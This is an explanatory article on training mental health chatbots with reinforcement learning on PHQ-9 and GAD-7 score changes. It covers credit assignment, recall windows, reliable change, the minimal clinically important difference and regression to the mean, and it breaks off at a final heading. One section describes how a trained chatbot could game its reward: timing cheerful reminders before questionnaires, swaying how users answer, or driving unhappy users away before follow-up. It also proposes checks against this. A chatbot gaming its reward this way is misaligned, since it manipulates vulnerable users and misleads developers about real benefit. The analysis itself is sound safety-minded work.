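# Attributing changes in depression and anxiety scores to individual chatbot replies

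## A questionnaire every two weeks and hundreds of chatbot replies

Mental health chatbots hold supportive conversations, by text or voice, with people who have depression or anxiety. Their developers usually judge them by short symptom questionnaires, which users answer at the start and again every few weeks. A chatbot may send hundreds of replies between two questionnaires. Some may help, some may do nothing and some may do harm. A developer who could tell them apart could train the chatbot to send more of the helpful ones. This could be done with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get a higher numerical reward. The fall in a user's symptom score is an obvious choice of reward, but it is hard to work out from that one number how much each of the hundreds of replies contributed to it.

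*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 305 users of Ash, a commercial chatbot. Conversations averaged 633 messages per user, over 18 separate days of use. The mean score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, was 15.5 at the start and 10.8 among the 218 people who answered at week 6. The study had no control group, two of its four authors worked for the company that makes Ash, and a third held advisor shares in it. In a randomised trial of Therabot, another chatbot, users sent 260 messages on average, and after four weeks their PHQ-9 scores had dropped by 6.13 points, compared with 2.63 points for people on a waiting list (Psychiatric News, 2025).

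### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested the depression questionnaire on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics. It asks how often, over the last two weeks, nine problems have bothered the person:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down, depressed or hopeless
- trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
- tiredness or low energy
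- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure
- trouble concentrating
- moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
- thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

"Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27. A further question, on how difficult the problems have made daily life, does not count towards the total.

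The Joint Commission's *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures* gives the example of a 43-year-old woman who complains of fatigue. Three of her answers score 1, two score 2 and three score 3, for a total of 16. Someone else could reach 16 by answering "more than half the days" to eight items. The total therefore doesn't show which symptoms a person has, or which ones changed between questionnaires. A fall of three points may mean that three problems each eased by one step, or that bad sleep went from nearly every day to not at all while everything else stayed the same.

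The GAD-7 is the equivalent questionnaire for anxiety. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, started with 13 candidate items and kept the seven that correlated best with the total. These cover feeling nervous or on edge, being unable to stop or control worrying, worrying too much about different things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability, and fear that something awful might happen. The GAD-7 uses the same answer options and two-week period as the PHQ-9, and its total ranges from 0 to 21.

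| Severity | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

The cutoffs between these bands don't mark distinct changes in a patient's condition. Kroenke and colleagues chose 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because clinicians find them easy to remember, and found that other cutoffs made no noticeable difference to their results. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for moving users into a lower band would give the same reward for a fall from 15 to 14 as for a fall from 19 to 10.

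How often people answer the questionnaires varies. In the English public therapy programme, patients complete measures of both depression and anxiety at every session, with the PHQ-9 for everyone and the GAD-7 as the default for anxiety. According to NHS England's *Service standards*, this yields outcome data on over 98% of patients who have a course of treatment. An instruction sheet from MHS Health Wisconsin (2014) suggests regular intervals, for example every two weeks. Ash users answered at weeks 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10, while *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* gives results for Therabot at four and eight weeks. A two-week schedule is convenient because the recall windows, the periods the questionnaires ask about, follow one another without gaps or overlaps. With weekly questionnaires, each window overlaps the previous one by a week.

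### A hypothetical user

Suppose a user enrols with a PHQ-9 score of 15 and the chatbot sends 300 replies over the next six weeks. The user answers the questionnaire at weeks 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the last score is 12. This ratio of replies to questionnaires is ordinary. Therabot's users sent 260 messages each, and a chatbot that answers every message sends about as many back. If the count of 633 messages for Ash includes both sides of the conversation, roughly half came from the chatbot.

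Which of the 300 replies, if any, earned the three points?

One user's transcript and four scores are compatible with several explanations of the fall in the score. Each reply could have contributed equally, which would be a hundredth of a point per reply on a scale whose smallest step is one point. A single conversation about sleep in week 3 could have produced nearly all of the improvement. Some replies could have lowered the score by five points in total while others raised it by two. The replies may also have had no effect, since people on the Therabot waiting list improved by 2.63 points in four weeks without the chatbot. Some of the fall may be measurement error, and the fall may be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that patients notice as an improvement.

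### How a training method would use the score

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the general setting, in which a program takes actions, receives rewards, and learns a rule of behaviour, or policy, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. For a chatbot, each action is a turn, meaning one reply at its place in the conversation. The policy is the whole trained language model, which reads the conversation so far, assigns a probability to every possible next reply, and draws one. The reward here is the number of points by which the user's PHQ-9 score falls.

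The simplest way to learn from such a reward is a policy-gradient update. The developer lets the model talk to many users, waits for their scores, and then shifts the model's parameters θ. Each user contributes a shift of

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is reply number $t$, $h_t$ is the conversation before it, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the model assigned to that reply. Moving the parameters $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the reply more probable. $R$ is the user's reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward across users, $T$ is the number of replies, and $\alpha$ is a small step size.

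The factor $(R-b)$ does not depend on $t$, so it is the same for every reply. If the average user improves by two points, the hypothetical user's three-point improvement gives a factor of +1, and the update raises the probability of all 300 replies, including the clumsy ones. A second user whose score did not change has a factor of −2, so the update lowers the probability of every reply that user received, even those identical to replies the first user received.

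This can work because a reply that helps will appear slightly more often among users who do well, so over enough users the pushes in its favour outweigh the pushes against it. The model must vary its replies, because if it always sent the same reply at a given point, there would be nothing to compare it with. The number of users needed depends on how large one reply's effect is relative to everything else that changes the score.

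Current methods for language models share this limitation. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) discusses group-relative methods, which score each whole attempt at a task against the others in its batch without identifying which step changed the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong move on its third turn, after which dozens of correct actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. Training on final outcomes has nonetheless worked very well for mathematical reasoning, where a developer can run a model on one problem repeatedly and compare the results within minutes. The same six weeks of a user's life can't be rerun to compare different chatbot replies.

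### What the credit could go to

Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to a later outcome. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961, and Pignatelli and colleagues define it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. For a chatbot, the credit could go to a single reply, a strategy or the whole policy, and each requires a different comparison.

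For a single turn, the usual measure is the advantage:

$$A(h_t,a_t) = q(h_t,a_t) - v(h_t)$$

Here $q$ is the average final fall in the score if the chatbot sends this particular reply and then carries on as usual, and $v$ is the average fall if it also chooses this reply in its usual way. Suppose a user mentions having stopped seeing friends. If people at this point in such a conversation improve by 3.00 points on average, and by 3.02 when the chatbot suggests arranging a walk with a friend, the suggestion is credited with 0.02 points. This figure depends on what the chatbot does later. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of picking up a key, which has no value under a policy that never opens the door. Similarly, planning a walk may help little if the chatbot never asks later whether it took place.

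When the only reward comes at the end, the user's result splits exactly into three parts:

$$R = v(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(h_t,a_t) + \text{chance}$$

The first term is the average fall for people who start where this user started and talk to this chatbot. The second is the sum of the credits for the 300 replies. "Chance" is the effect of anything the user did, or that happened in the world, beyond what was expected at each point. The three-point fall might consist of 2.5 points expected from the outset, 0.1 from better than usual replies and 0.4 from a good month at work. If every reply the chatbot could have sent were equally good, all 300 credits would be zero. The chatbot as a whole might still have caused the entire fall, because the first term includes the benefit it gives everyone, along with any recovery that would have happened anyway.

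Separating that mixture requires a comparison with another policy or with no chatbot. The Therabot trial compared offering the chatbot with waiting, so the 3.5-point difference between 6.13 and 2.63 can be attributed to the offer of Therabot as a whole. Hull and colleagues had no comparison group for Ash and did not analyse the content of the conversations, so their figures can't show that the chatbot or any of its replies changed users' scores. Their statistical model also placed 48% of users in a group labelled non-responders, which illustrates that a policy's average can cover very different results.

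Human therapists can also be compared as policies. Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, analysed PHQ-9 scores from 4,034 patients treated by 61 therapists in an English service. Differences between therapists accounted for 5.8% of the variation in outcome after adjustment for the patients' recorded characteristics. Patients of the eight therapists with clearly above-average results improved by a mean of 9.9 points, compared with 4.2 points for patients of the ten with clearly below-average results. Patients were not randomly assigned to therapists, so some of the gap may come from differences that the service did not record. Even a randomised comparison would not show what the better therapists said.

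A strategy is a recurring kind of reply, broader than a single turn and narrower than a policy. *DiagESC* (Seo and Lee, 2024) drew on a collection of support conversations that labels the supporter's messages by strategy, with categories such as restatement, reflection of feeling, self-disclosure and reassurance. These labels let a developer pool evidence across replies whose exact wording may occur only once. For example, a thousand users might together receive 40,000 open questions. But an average over those questions combines well-timed and badly timed ones, so it is little help in deciding whether to ask one now.

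### Delay and sparsity

The symptom score arrives late, and one score covers many conversations. Pignatelli and colleagues list delayed rewards and sparse rewards as separate issues, and either can occur without the other. Someone on a diet who weighs themselves every morning has plenty of measurements, but a change in eating habits takes weeks to show. When a language model writes 200 lines of reasoning and receives a single score a second later, there is almost no delay, but that score still has to be divided among the 200 lines.

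The longer the gap between a reply and a questionnaire, the more time other causes have to affect the score. For a reply on the first day, the first score it could affect comes two weeks later and the last comes six weeks later. In the meantime, the user may change jobs, fall out with a partner or start a medication. Among the Ash users, 36% were taking psychiatric medication and 24% were in psychotherapy as well.

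The scores would still be sparse even if nothing but the chatbot affected them during those weeks. The hypothetical user provides three scores after the first, or about one for every hundred replies. The scores at weeks 2 and 4 help a little. A reply in week 5 cannot have caused a change that appeared by week 4, so a training method can leave the earlier changes out of that reply's reward. But it still cannot separate the effects of individual replies in weeks 5 and 6.

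More frequent questionnaires would provide more scores, but much of the delay between a reply and a change in scores would remain. Seo and Lee generated conversations in which the supporter works in questions about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. A chatbot that did this every day would collect 42 scores in six weeks instead of three. Each answer would still describe the previous two weeks, and a user who agreed on Monday to start seeing friends again would have little to report on Tuesday.

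## What the questionnaires record: recall, measurement error and the smallest change that matters

### Which days a score covers

A PHQ-9 filled in on day 14 covers days 1 to 14. A reply on day 1 that helps from the next day onwards can improve 13 of those days, while an equally good reply on day 13 can improve only one. Most of the later reply's benefit will appear in the score on day 28.

A user might sleep badly every night through day 10, when the chatbot suggests a fixed bedtime, and sleep well from day 11. On day 14 the user counts ten bad nights and answers "more than half the days", so the sleep item drops from 3 to 2. On day 28 there are no bad nights to count, so it drops to 0. A training method that credited each drop to replies from the same two weeks would attribute two of the three points to replies from weeks 3 and 4, which had nothing to do with the improvement. To avoid this,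 the method has to credit each reply with part of the later changes too, but then the reply also gets credit for the effects of whatever else happened in those weeks.

The answer options make the timing even coarser. If a user feels down on 11 days in one fortnight and on 8 in the next, the answer is "more than half the days" both times and the item's score does not change. If the number then drops from 8 to 7, the answer becomes "several days" and the score falls by a point.

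Weekly questionnaires give finer timing, but they are easy to misread because the windows overlap. Suppose for simplicity that the score just adds up the symptoms of the two weeks it covers. If $W_k$ is the amount of symptoms in week $k$ and $S_k$ is the score at the end of that week, then

$$S_k = W_{k-1} + W_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_k - S_{k-1} = W_k - W_{k-2}$$

A weekly change in the score compares the week just ended with the week two weeks earlier, because the week that both recall windows share cancels out. If a user improves for good at the start of week 3, half of the fall in the score appears at the end of week 3 and the other half at the end of week 4. The English therapy programme has this problem whenever its sessions are weekly. Fortnightly questionnaires avoid the overlap, but the scores don't show whether an improvement began in week 3 or week 4.

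### How well people remember two weeks

These calculations assume that people give all fourteen days equal weight when they answer. *Peak-end bias in retrospective recall of depressive symptoms on the PHQ-9* (2023) tested this on 4,322 medical interns who rated their mood every day for two weeks. The average of each intern's worst and most recent ratings correlated more strongly with the PHQ-9 than the average of all their ratings did. The difference was modest, but it suggests that one very bad day, or the day before the questionnaire, can carry more than a fourteenth of the weight.

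A smaller study found no such preference for recent days. In *Relationship between daily rated depression symptom severity and the retrospective self-report* (2023), 80 depressed psychiatric outpatients rated five symptoms five times a day for 12 days and then completed the PHQ-9. Ratings from early and late in the period correlated with the questionnaire about equally well, at 0.3 to 0.6. The two results may be compatible. The interns' measure combined the worst day with the latest one, so the worst day could account for most of the effect. The outpatients' symptoms also changed little from day to day, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.9, which makes a preference for recent days hard to detect.

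Chung and Park (2026), in *Identifying Symptom Dynamics and Profiles of Subgroups at Risk for Major Depression*, asked 695 Korean adults each day for two weeks whether they had experienced each of 20 symptoms in the last 24 hours. The questions came from a different depression scale, the CESD-R. On day 14 the participants also recalled how many days they had had each symptom. A statistical model using the recalled numbers explained 35.5% of the variation in the daily answers. Bad memory can't account for all of the rest, because even someone who correctly recalls five days of poor sleep hasn't said which five. A developer would need those dates to connect the poor sleep with particular replies.

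Researchers disagree about whether people recall their symptoms as worse or better than they were. *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life*, a review of studies that use momentary ratings, describes work by Ben-Zeev and Young in which depressed inpatients recalled 7 of 13 symptoms as more severe than they had rated them at the time. In the pilot study *Recall bias affects pain and depression assessment in multimorbidity*, 18 older adults also recalled their symptoms as slightly worse. But *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention* describes a study by Torous and colleagues in which people gave more severe answers to PHQ-9 questions in a daily app than on paper. A constant bias would not affect a reward based on change, because it would cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other. A bias that changes as people recover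 would distort the reward, which could happen, for instance, if low mood makes bad days easier to remember.

Asking more often reduces reliance on memory but doesn't remove measurement error. Haddox, Mackin and Griffin (2026), in *Psychometric properties and validity of a Mobile Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, had 280 depressed adults answer an adapted PHQ-9 three times a day. The results were more stable than the ordinary questionnaire's, but slightly less than half of the fluctuations within a person were reliable by one of two methods.

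### Measurement error and reliable change

The same person in the same condition may score 14 on Monday and 16 on Tuesday. Psychologists usually treat an observed score as the sum of a true score and a random error. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in scores between people that comes from differences in their true scores. Researchers can estimate it by giving the questionnaire twice to people whose condition has had little time to change. For the PHQ-9, Saxon and colleagues quote a test-retest reliability of 0.84.

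Suppose the scores in a group of users have a standard deviation of 5, and so a variance of 25. With a reliability of 0.84, true differences between users account for 21 of the 25 and error for the remaining 4. The standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the true one, is the square root of 4:

$$\text{SEM} = SD\sqrt{1-r} = 5\sqrt{1-0.84} = 2 \text{ points}$$

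A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the error variances add:

$$SE_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.83, \qquad 1.96 \times 2.83 \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

If errors follow a normal curve, 95% of people whose condition has not changed will have two scores within 5.5 points of each other. Because PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a single user's score must change by 6 points before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, traces the idea of reliable change to Jacobson and colleagues, who introduced it in 1984. The hypothetical user's fall from 15 to 12 is well short of the 6-point threshold, and about 14% of users with no true change would show a fall at least that large.

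English therapy services use thresholds of 6 points for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7, according to Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*. The PHQ-9 threshold agrees with the calculation above, but that calculation depends on the standard deviation. In the study by Saxon and colleagues, patients' scores had a standard deviation of 4.48 at intake and 6.93 at the last session. With a reliability of 0.84, these give thresholds of 5.0 and 7.7 points. The 5.0-point threshold is probably too low, because the study took only patients above a cutoff, which narrows the spread of scores without making the answers more accurate.

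The GAD-7 threshold of 4 looks low. In the two trials that Bauer-Staeb and her co-authors analysed, GAD-7 scores at the start had standard deviations of 5.05 and 5.28. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Therapist-Supported, Smartphone-Based Intervention for Elevated Symptoms of Depression* (Economides, Ranta and colleagues, 2019) reports an internal consistency of 0.89 for the GAD-7, a measure of how well the items agree with one another at one sitting. Using that as the reliability gives thresholds of 4.6 and 4.9 points, so a person's score would have to change by 5. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* (Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow, 2023) does use 5. A threshold of 4 would suit a group with a standard deviation of about 4.3 or less.

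These thresholds apply to individuals. Random errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of users, so a developer comparing two chatbots can detect a mean difference far smaller than 6 points. Even when a change exceeds the threshold, the developer cannot tell from its size what caused it.

When a training method gives a separate reward for each fortnight, an error in one score can distort two rewards. If measurement error makes the week-4 score two points too high, the user appears to do two points worse than they really did in weeks 3 and 4, and two points better in weeks 5 and 6. The method then rewards the earlier replies too little and the later ones too much. A single reward for the whole six weeks is unaffected by the week-4 error, but it does not show when the user improved.

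### The smallest change that patients notice

The minimal clinically important difference, or MCID, is the smallest fall in a score at which patients feel better. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) studied it in *How much change is enough?* without giving any treatment. They searched the records of general practices in Bristol, Liverpool and York for patients with depression or depressive symptoms in the past year, and wrote to 7,721 of them. Of the 563 who agreed to take part, 400 completed all four interviews, which took place two weeks apart. Most were taking antidepressants.

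At each interview the patients completed the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the Beck Depression Inventory, and said whether they felt a lot better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or a lot worse than two weeks before. Kounali and her co-authors merged the two "better" answers and the two "worse" ones. They divided the patients into three severity groups using a separate computerised interview from the start of the study. They then looked for the fall in score that best separated people who felt better from people who felt the same.

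For the PHQ-9, this threshold was about 2 points in all three groups. For the GAD-7, it was 2 points in the low and moderate groups and 1 in the high group. In the moderate group, the scores of patients who felt better had fallen by an average of 21% on the PHQ-9 and 27% on the GAD-7. The threshold did not classify individuals well, especially those with mild symptoms. Among people who felt better, only 35% of the low group had PHQ-9 scores that fell by more than the threshold, compared with 60% or more in the higher-severity groups.

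Patients who said they felt the same also had lower scores, though their falls were smaller. Kounali and colleagues say this is not well understood, and suggest that people consider more than the listed symptoms when they judge how they feel. In one of the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues analysed, PHQ-9 scores also fell over the first two weeks, by 0.95 points among people who felt "about the same" and by 3.57 among those who felt "slightly better". A reward based on points would therefore count some falls that users did not notice.

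Bauer-Staeb and her co-authors combined data from two British trials with 1,122 participants. One compared the antidepressant sertraline with a placebo, and the other added cognitive behavioural therapy to usual care for people whose depression had not responded to medication. The researchers defined the MCID as the fall in score at which a patient has a 50% chance of saying they feel better, and estimated it separately for each starting score. The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7. On the PHQ-9, it rose from 3 points for someone who started at 10 to 5 points at 15, 8 points at 20 and 14 points at 27.

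This dependence on severity is partly because someone who goes from 24 to 21 still has most of the symptoms on most days, and may feel no different. People with extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average next time (regression to the mean), so a fall from a very high score is weaker evidence that the person feels better. People with minimal symptoms had at least a 50% chance of reporting improvement even if their score didn't fall, probably because the questionnaire has too little room at the bottom of its scale to register how they feel.

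The difference between 2 points and 3.7 comes partly from the definitions. Kounali and colleagues compared people who felt better with people who felt the same, while Bauer-Staeb and colleagues grouped "the same" with "worse", which they say may have raised their estimates. Their sample also included many people with severe depression, and some participants judged their change over months instead of two weeks. When Bauer-Staeb and colleagues used only the milder trial and subtracted the average fall among people who felt the same from the average fall among people who felt slightly better, they also got about 2 points.

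Older rules are stricter. Economides and colleagues credit Löwe and colleagues with the rule that a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is clinically significant. They attribute another rule to the questionnaire's developers, which requires the score to halve and end below 10. The hypothetical user who went from 15 to 12 meets neither of these rules, so the choice of rule affects whether that change counts.

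| Rule | Fall needed from a PHQ-9 score of 15 | Does a fall to 12 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold between feeling better and feeling the same | about 2 | Yes |
| 50% chance of feeling better | 5 | No |
| Older fixed rule | 5 | No |
| Reliable change in English services | 6 | No |
| Score halves and ends below 10 | 8 | No |

The MCID and the reliable-change threshold can differ because the first depends on how much improvement patients notice and the second on the questionnaire's measurement error. With a perfectly accurate depression questionnaire, the reliable-change threshold would drop to almost nothing, but patients would still need about the same improvement before they noticed it. On the PHQ-9, a two-point fall may be large enough to notice but too small to distinguish from measurement error in any one person.

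The MCID makes sense as a threshold for the total benefit a person gets from the chatbot, not as a minimum for the effect of a single reply. An improvement of 0.02 points from one suggestion is far too small for a user to notice, but 150 such suggestions would add up to three points.

### Rewarding only the falls that cross a cut-off

Using the MCID as a cutoff for rewards in training would discard a lot of the information in users' scores. Suppose a developer gave a reward of 1 when a user's score fell by at least 5 points and 0 otherwise. This would reward only changes that are likely to matter to users, but a fall of 12 points would get the same reward as a fall of 5, and a user who got 10 points worse would count the same as one who got 4 points better.

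The loss also makes good replies harder to find. Suppose users' falls follow a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a slightly better chatbot would shift the whole curve by a small amount. With a cut-off at $c$, let $z = (c-\mu)/\sigma$, let $p$ be the share of users who cross it, and let $\varphi(z)$ be the height of the standard normal curve at $z$. The efficiency of the yes-or-no reward, compared with a reward in points, is

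$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If scores fall by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, about 31% of users reach a cut-off of 5 points. The efficiency is then 0.58, so the developer would need about 1.7 times as many users with the cut-off as without it to detect the same improvement. Setting the cut-off at the average fall, which is the best possible place, would still require nearly 1.6 times as many.

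The choice of cut-off also determines which users the chatbot learns to help. Wheeler and colleagues studied the effect of cut-offs in 7,064 patients of an English therapy service. The service counted patients as recovered if they finished below 10 on the PHQ-9 and below 8 on the GAD-7. Among eligible patients, 48.6% of those with moderate depression at the start met this rule, compared with 22.9% of those with severe depression. When the researchers used the same answers but instead required a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7, patients who started with more severe symptoms became more likely to succeed.

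Wheeler and his co-authors worried that a service paid by results might select the patients most likely to succeed. A chatbot that accepts everyone can't do that, but its training could still favour some users. With a reward for finishing below 10, replies that helped someone move from 24 to 14 would earn nothing, while a one-point fall from 10 would earn the full reward. If people with severe depression need different replies from people near the cut-off, the chatbot would mostly learn what suits the second group. Using an MCID that depends on the starting score would spread the rewards more fairly, but a fall of 4 from 15 would still earn nothing. It makes more sense to train on the number of points a score falls, counting rises as negative, and use the MCID afterwards to judge whether the trained chatbot helps people enough to matter.

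### Lower scores without fewer symptoms

So far a lower score has meant fewer symptoms, give or take some error. People can also change how they answer.

Repeated questioning alone may lower symptom scores. In the study by Chung and Park, the average score from daily answers fell from 14.29 in the first week to 11.11 in the second, and the score from weekly recall fell from 12.46 to 11.17, although the study offered no treatment. Chung and Park think that watching one's own symptoms may improve them. People may also have become less inclined to report their symptoms, and the study can't separate the two explanations because it had no group that answered only once, at the end. In either case, if a chatbot had asked about symptoms every day, the drop would be credited to the chatbot.

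People may also change their standards. Someone who learns in therapy to recognise low mood could report it more often, and someone who has got used to it could report it less. González-Blanch, Medrano and colleagues (2018), in *Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time*, looked for signs of this in 218 Spanish patients who took the PHQ-9 twice, three months apart, while receiving group therapy or usual care. The relation between the nine items and the depression they are meant to measure stayed stable, which is good evidence that patients did not reinterpret a few of the items. But if they had become more lenient on all nine at once, the result would have looked just like a real improvement.

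Many people do not interpret the PHQ-9's instructions as its developers intended. The questionnaire asks how often problems have "bothered" a person, but the answer options are about frequency. Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, asked 342 people with depression how they had answered a slightly adapted eight-item version. Only 11.7% had answered by how often the problems bothered them, while 47.1% had answered by how often the problems occurred and 41.2% had considered both. A chatbot could therefore receive different rewards for the same reply from different users. If the reply helps someone stop worrying about a symptom that continues, the score will fall only if that person takes being bothered into account.

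The same person may also change how they read the questions. When Panayiotou and her co-authors asked participants how they would answer in future, the number who would consider both rose from 141 to 187, so at least 46 people intended to change their approach. A conversation about what it means to be bothered by a symptom could also change how someone answers, and lower the score without changing the number of bad days.

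Users who have grown fond of a chatbot, or who know that its developer hopes for good results, may want to please and so choose "several days" where "more than half the days" would be more accurate. This is a familiar worry about any treatment whose recipients rate their own progress. Reinforcement learning adds a further danger, because training rewards lower scores whatever the reason for them.

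Training can teach a chatbot to influence the answers even if no one programs it to. If some versions of a reply happen to remind users of their progress the evening before the questionnaire, and those users then answer more cheerfully, training will make such reminders more frequent. If recent days affect the answers more, as the study of medical interns suggests, a pleasant conversation on day 13 could be rewarded more than useful advice on day 3. The risk is greater when the chatbot asks the PHQ-9 questions itself, as in the conversations that Seo and Lee generated, because it can then influence both the wording and people's mood as they answer.

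Missing answers can have the same effect. More than a quarter of the Ash users did not answer at week 6. If a developer calculated the reward only from those who answered, a chatbot could raise its average reward by driving unhappy users away before the questionnaire. Wheeler and colleagues mention reports of similar gaming in hospitals, where staff took the wheels off trolleys to count them as beds and meet a waiting-time target.

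A developer can reduce these risks by sending the questionnaire separately from the chatbot, at fixed times, and by following up people who stop using it. Clinicians could also interview a sample of users without knowing which version of the chatbot each user had. If training lowered PHQ-9 scores but not the interviewers' ratings, the chatbot had probably learned to change answers more than symptoms. Interviews are an imperfect check because, as *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* points out, clinicians also rely on what people tell them about past weeks.

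## Change the chatbot did not cause: regression to the mean, recovery and life events

Even an accurate and honestly reported fall in the score may have nothing to do with the chatbot, because people with depression often improve without it. Some enrol during an unusually bad fortnight, some are near the end of an episode, and others find work, make up with a partner or start an antidepressant. A developer who uses the whole fall as a reward credits the chatbot with these improvements too.

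### Regression to the mean

Suppose a large group of adults answer the PHQ-9 twice, six weeks apart, with no treatment in between. The group averages 8 both times, the spread of scores stays the same, and the correlation between people's first and second scores is 0.7. The best straight-line prediction for someone who first scored 15 is

$$\text{expected second score} = \text{mean} + \text{correlation}\times(\text{first score}-\text{mean}) = 8 + 0.7\times(15-8) = 12.9$$

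That is a fall of 2.1 points without treatment, which could account for most of the hypothetical user's drop from 15 to 12.

The score falls because some of what made it so high was temporary. If measurement error were the only temporary influence, the correlation would equal the PHQ-9's test-retest reliability of 0.84, and the expected fall would be 1.1 points. The remaining point of the fall comes from real changes in symptoms over six weeks, since someone in a very bad fortnight is more likely to have a better one next than a worse one.

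The formula has to use the mean of the population the user comes from. In a population with long-standing depression and a mean of 14, a person who scored 15 would be expected to drop only to 14.7 the next time. A developer usually doesn't know which population a new user belongs to, so they can't use the formula to calculate a correction for each person.

People tend to look for help when they feel worst. Someone whose score drifts between 8 and 16 over a year is more likely to download a mental health app in a month when it is 16. An entry cut-off of 10 strengthens the effect, because someone who usually scores 10 qualifies in a bad week with a 12 but not in a good week with an 8. If scores in the first population follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5, the people at or above 10 average about 13.3 at entry and 11.7 six weeks later, a fall of 1.6 points, although the mean of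 the whole population does not change.

Such falls appear before treatment has had time to work. In *The association between patient engagement and treatment outcome in guided internet-delivered CBT*, the PHQ-9 scores of 326 patients had already dropped by about a third of a standard deviation between their initial assessment and the first module of an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory*, patients who said they felt the same had still improved by 6.4 points in two trials and 4.4 in a third, on a 63-point scale. The paper points to regression to the mean, because the trials had selected people with high scores.

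Regression to the mean can produce a drop in scores followed by a plateau, which is easy to mistake for a treatment effect. *Treating Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults Using Remote Intensive Outpatient Programs* reports that clients' mean score fell from 14.7 at intake to 10.1 at discharge and was 10.0 three months later. The paper argues that spontaneous remission could not have been the only cause, since the improvement stopped when treatment did. But this pattern doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because scores that were temporarily high at intake would fall to their usual level and then stay near it.

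A developer can reduce the effect of regression to the mean by giving the questionnaire twice before the chatbot starts, using the first score to decide whom to enroll and the second as the baseline. Most of the drop from an unusually high first score will then happen before the chatbot sends a reply.

### Recovery without treatment

Episodes of depression often end without treatment. *Remission in Depression and Associated Factors at Different Assessment Times* cites a 2014 meta-analysis of primary care patients with undiagnosed depression, in which about a quarter were in remission within three months, a third within six and half within a year. If remissions were spread evenly over the first three months, roughly 12% of such patients would recover during a six-week chatbot programme. Chatbot users may differ from these patients, whose undiagnosed depression may have been milder.

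Young people recover at a similar rate. In *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety*, which combines five studies, 54% improved or recovered within a year without specific mental health treatment. The individual studies ranged from 47% to 64%. Some of this recovery is regression to the mean, which is hard to separate from other improvement when participants start with high scores.

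The first two sites of the English public therapy programme reported recovery rates of 55–56% among people who attended at least twice, but *Improving access to psychological therapy* cautions that such rates have to be compared with natural recovery. *Is remission of depressive symptoms in primary care a realistic goal?* covers 13 randomised trials with 3,202 patients, in which remission rates were 50–67% with active treatments, 35% with usual care and 32% with a placebo pill. The trials were too different for a formal comparison, but many of the patients who recovered during treatment would probably have recovered anyway.

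Particular techniques may account for little of even the improvement that treatment causes. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes work by Cuijpers and colleagues on non-directive supportive therapy. They attributed nearly a third of the improvement in depression to spontaneous remission and nearly half to "nonspecific factors", such as attention from a sympathetic person. That leaves about a fifth for the methods that distinguish one therapy from another. If chatbots are similar, much of their benefit may come from features that nearly all their replies share, and comparing replies would not detect that benefit.

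Developers can't subtract a standard amount for recovery, because the amount that control groups improve varies too much. *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety* reviews trials of digital help for people waiting for psychotherapy. In one trial, the control group's mean depression score fell 26%, from 35.2 to 25.9, while the treated group's fell from 37.0 to 27.0. Control groups in three other trials improved by 15%, 2% and 0%. In *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases*, where participants had arthritis or diabetes and a mean starting PHQ-9 score of only 8.2, the control group did not change either.

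### Life events and other treatment

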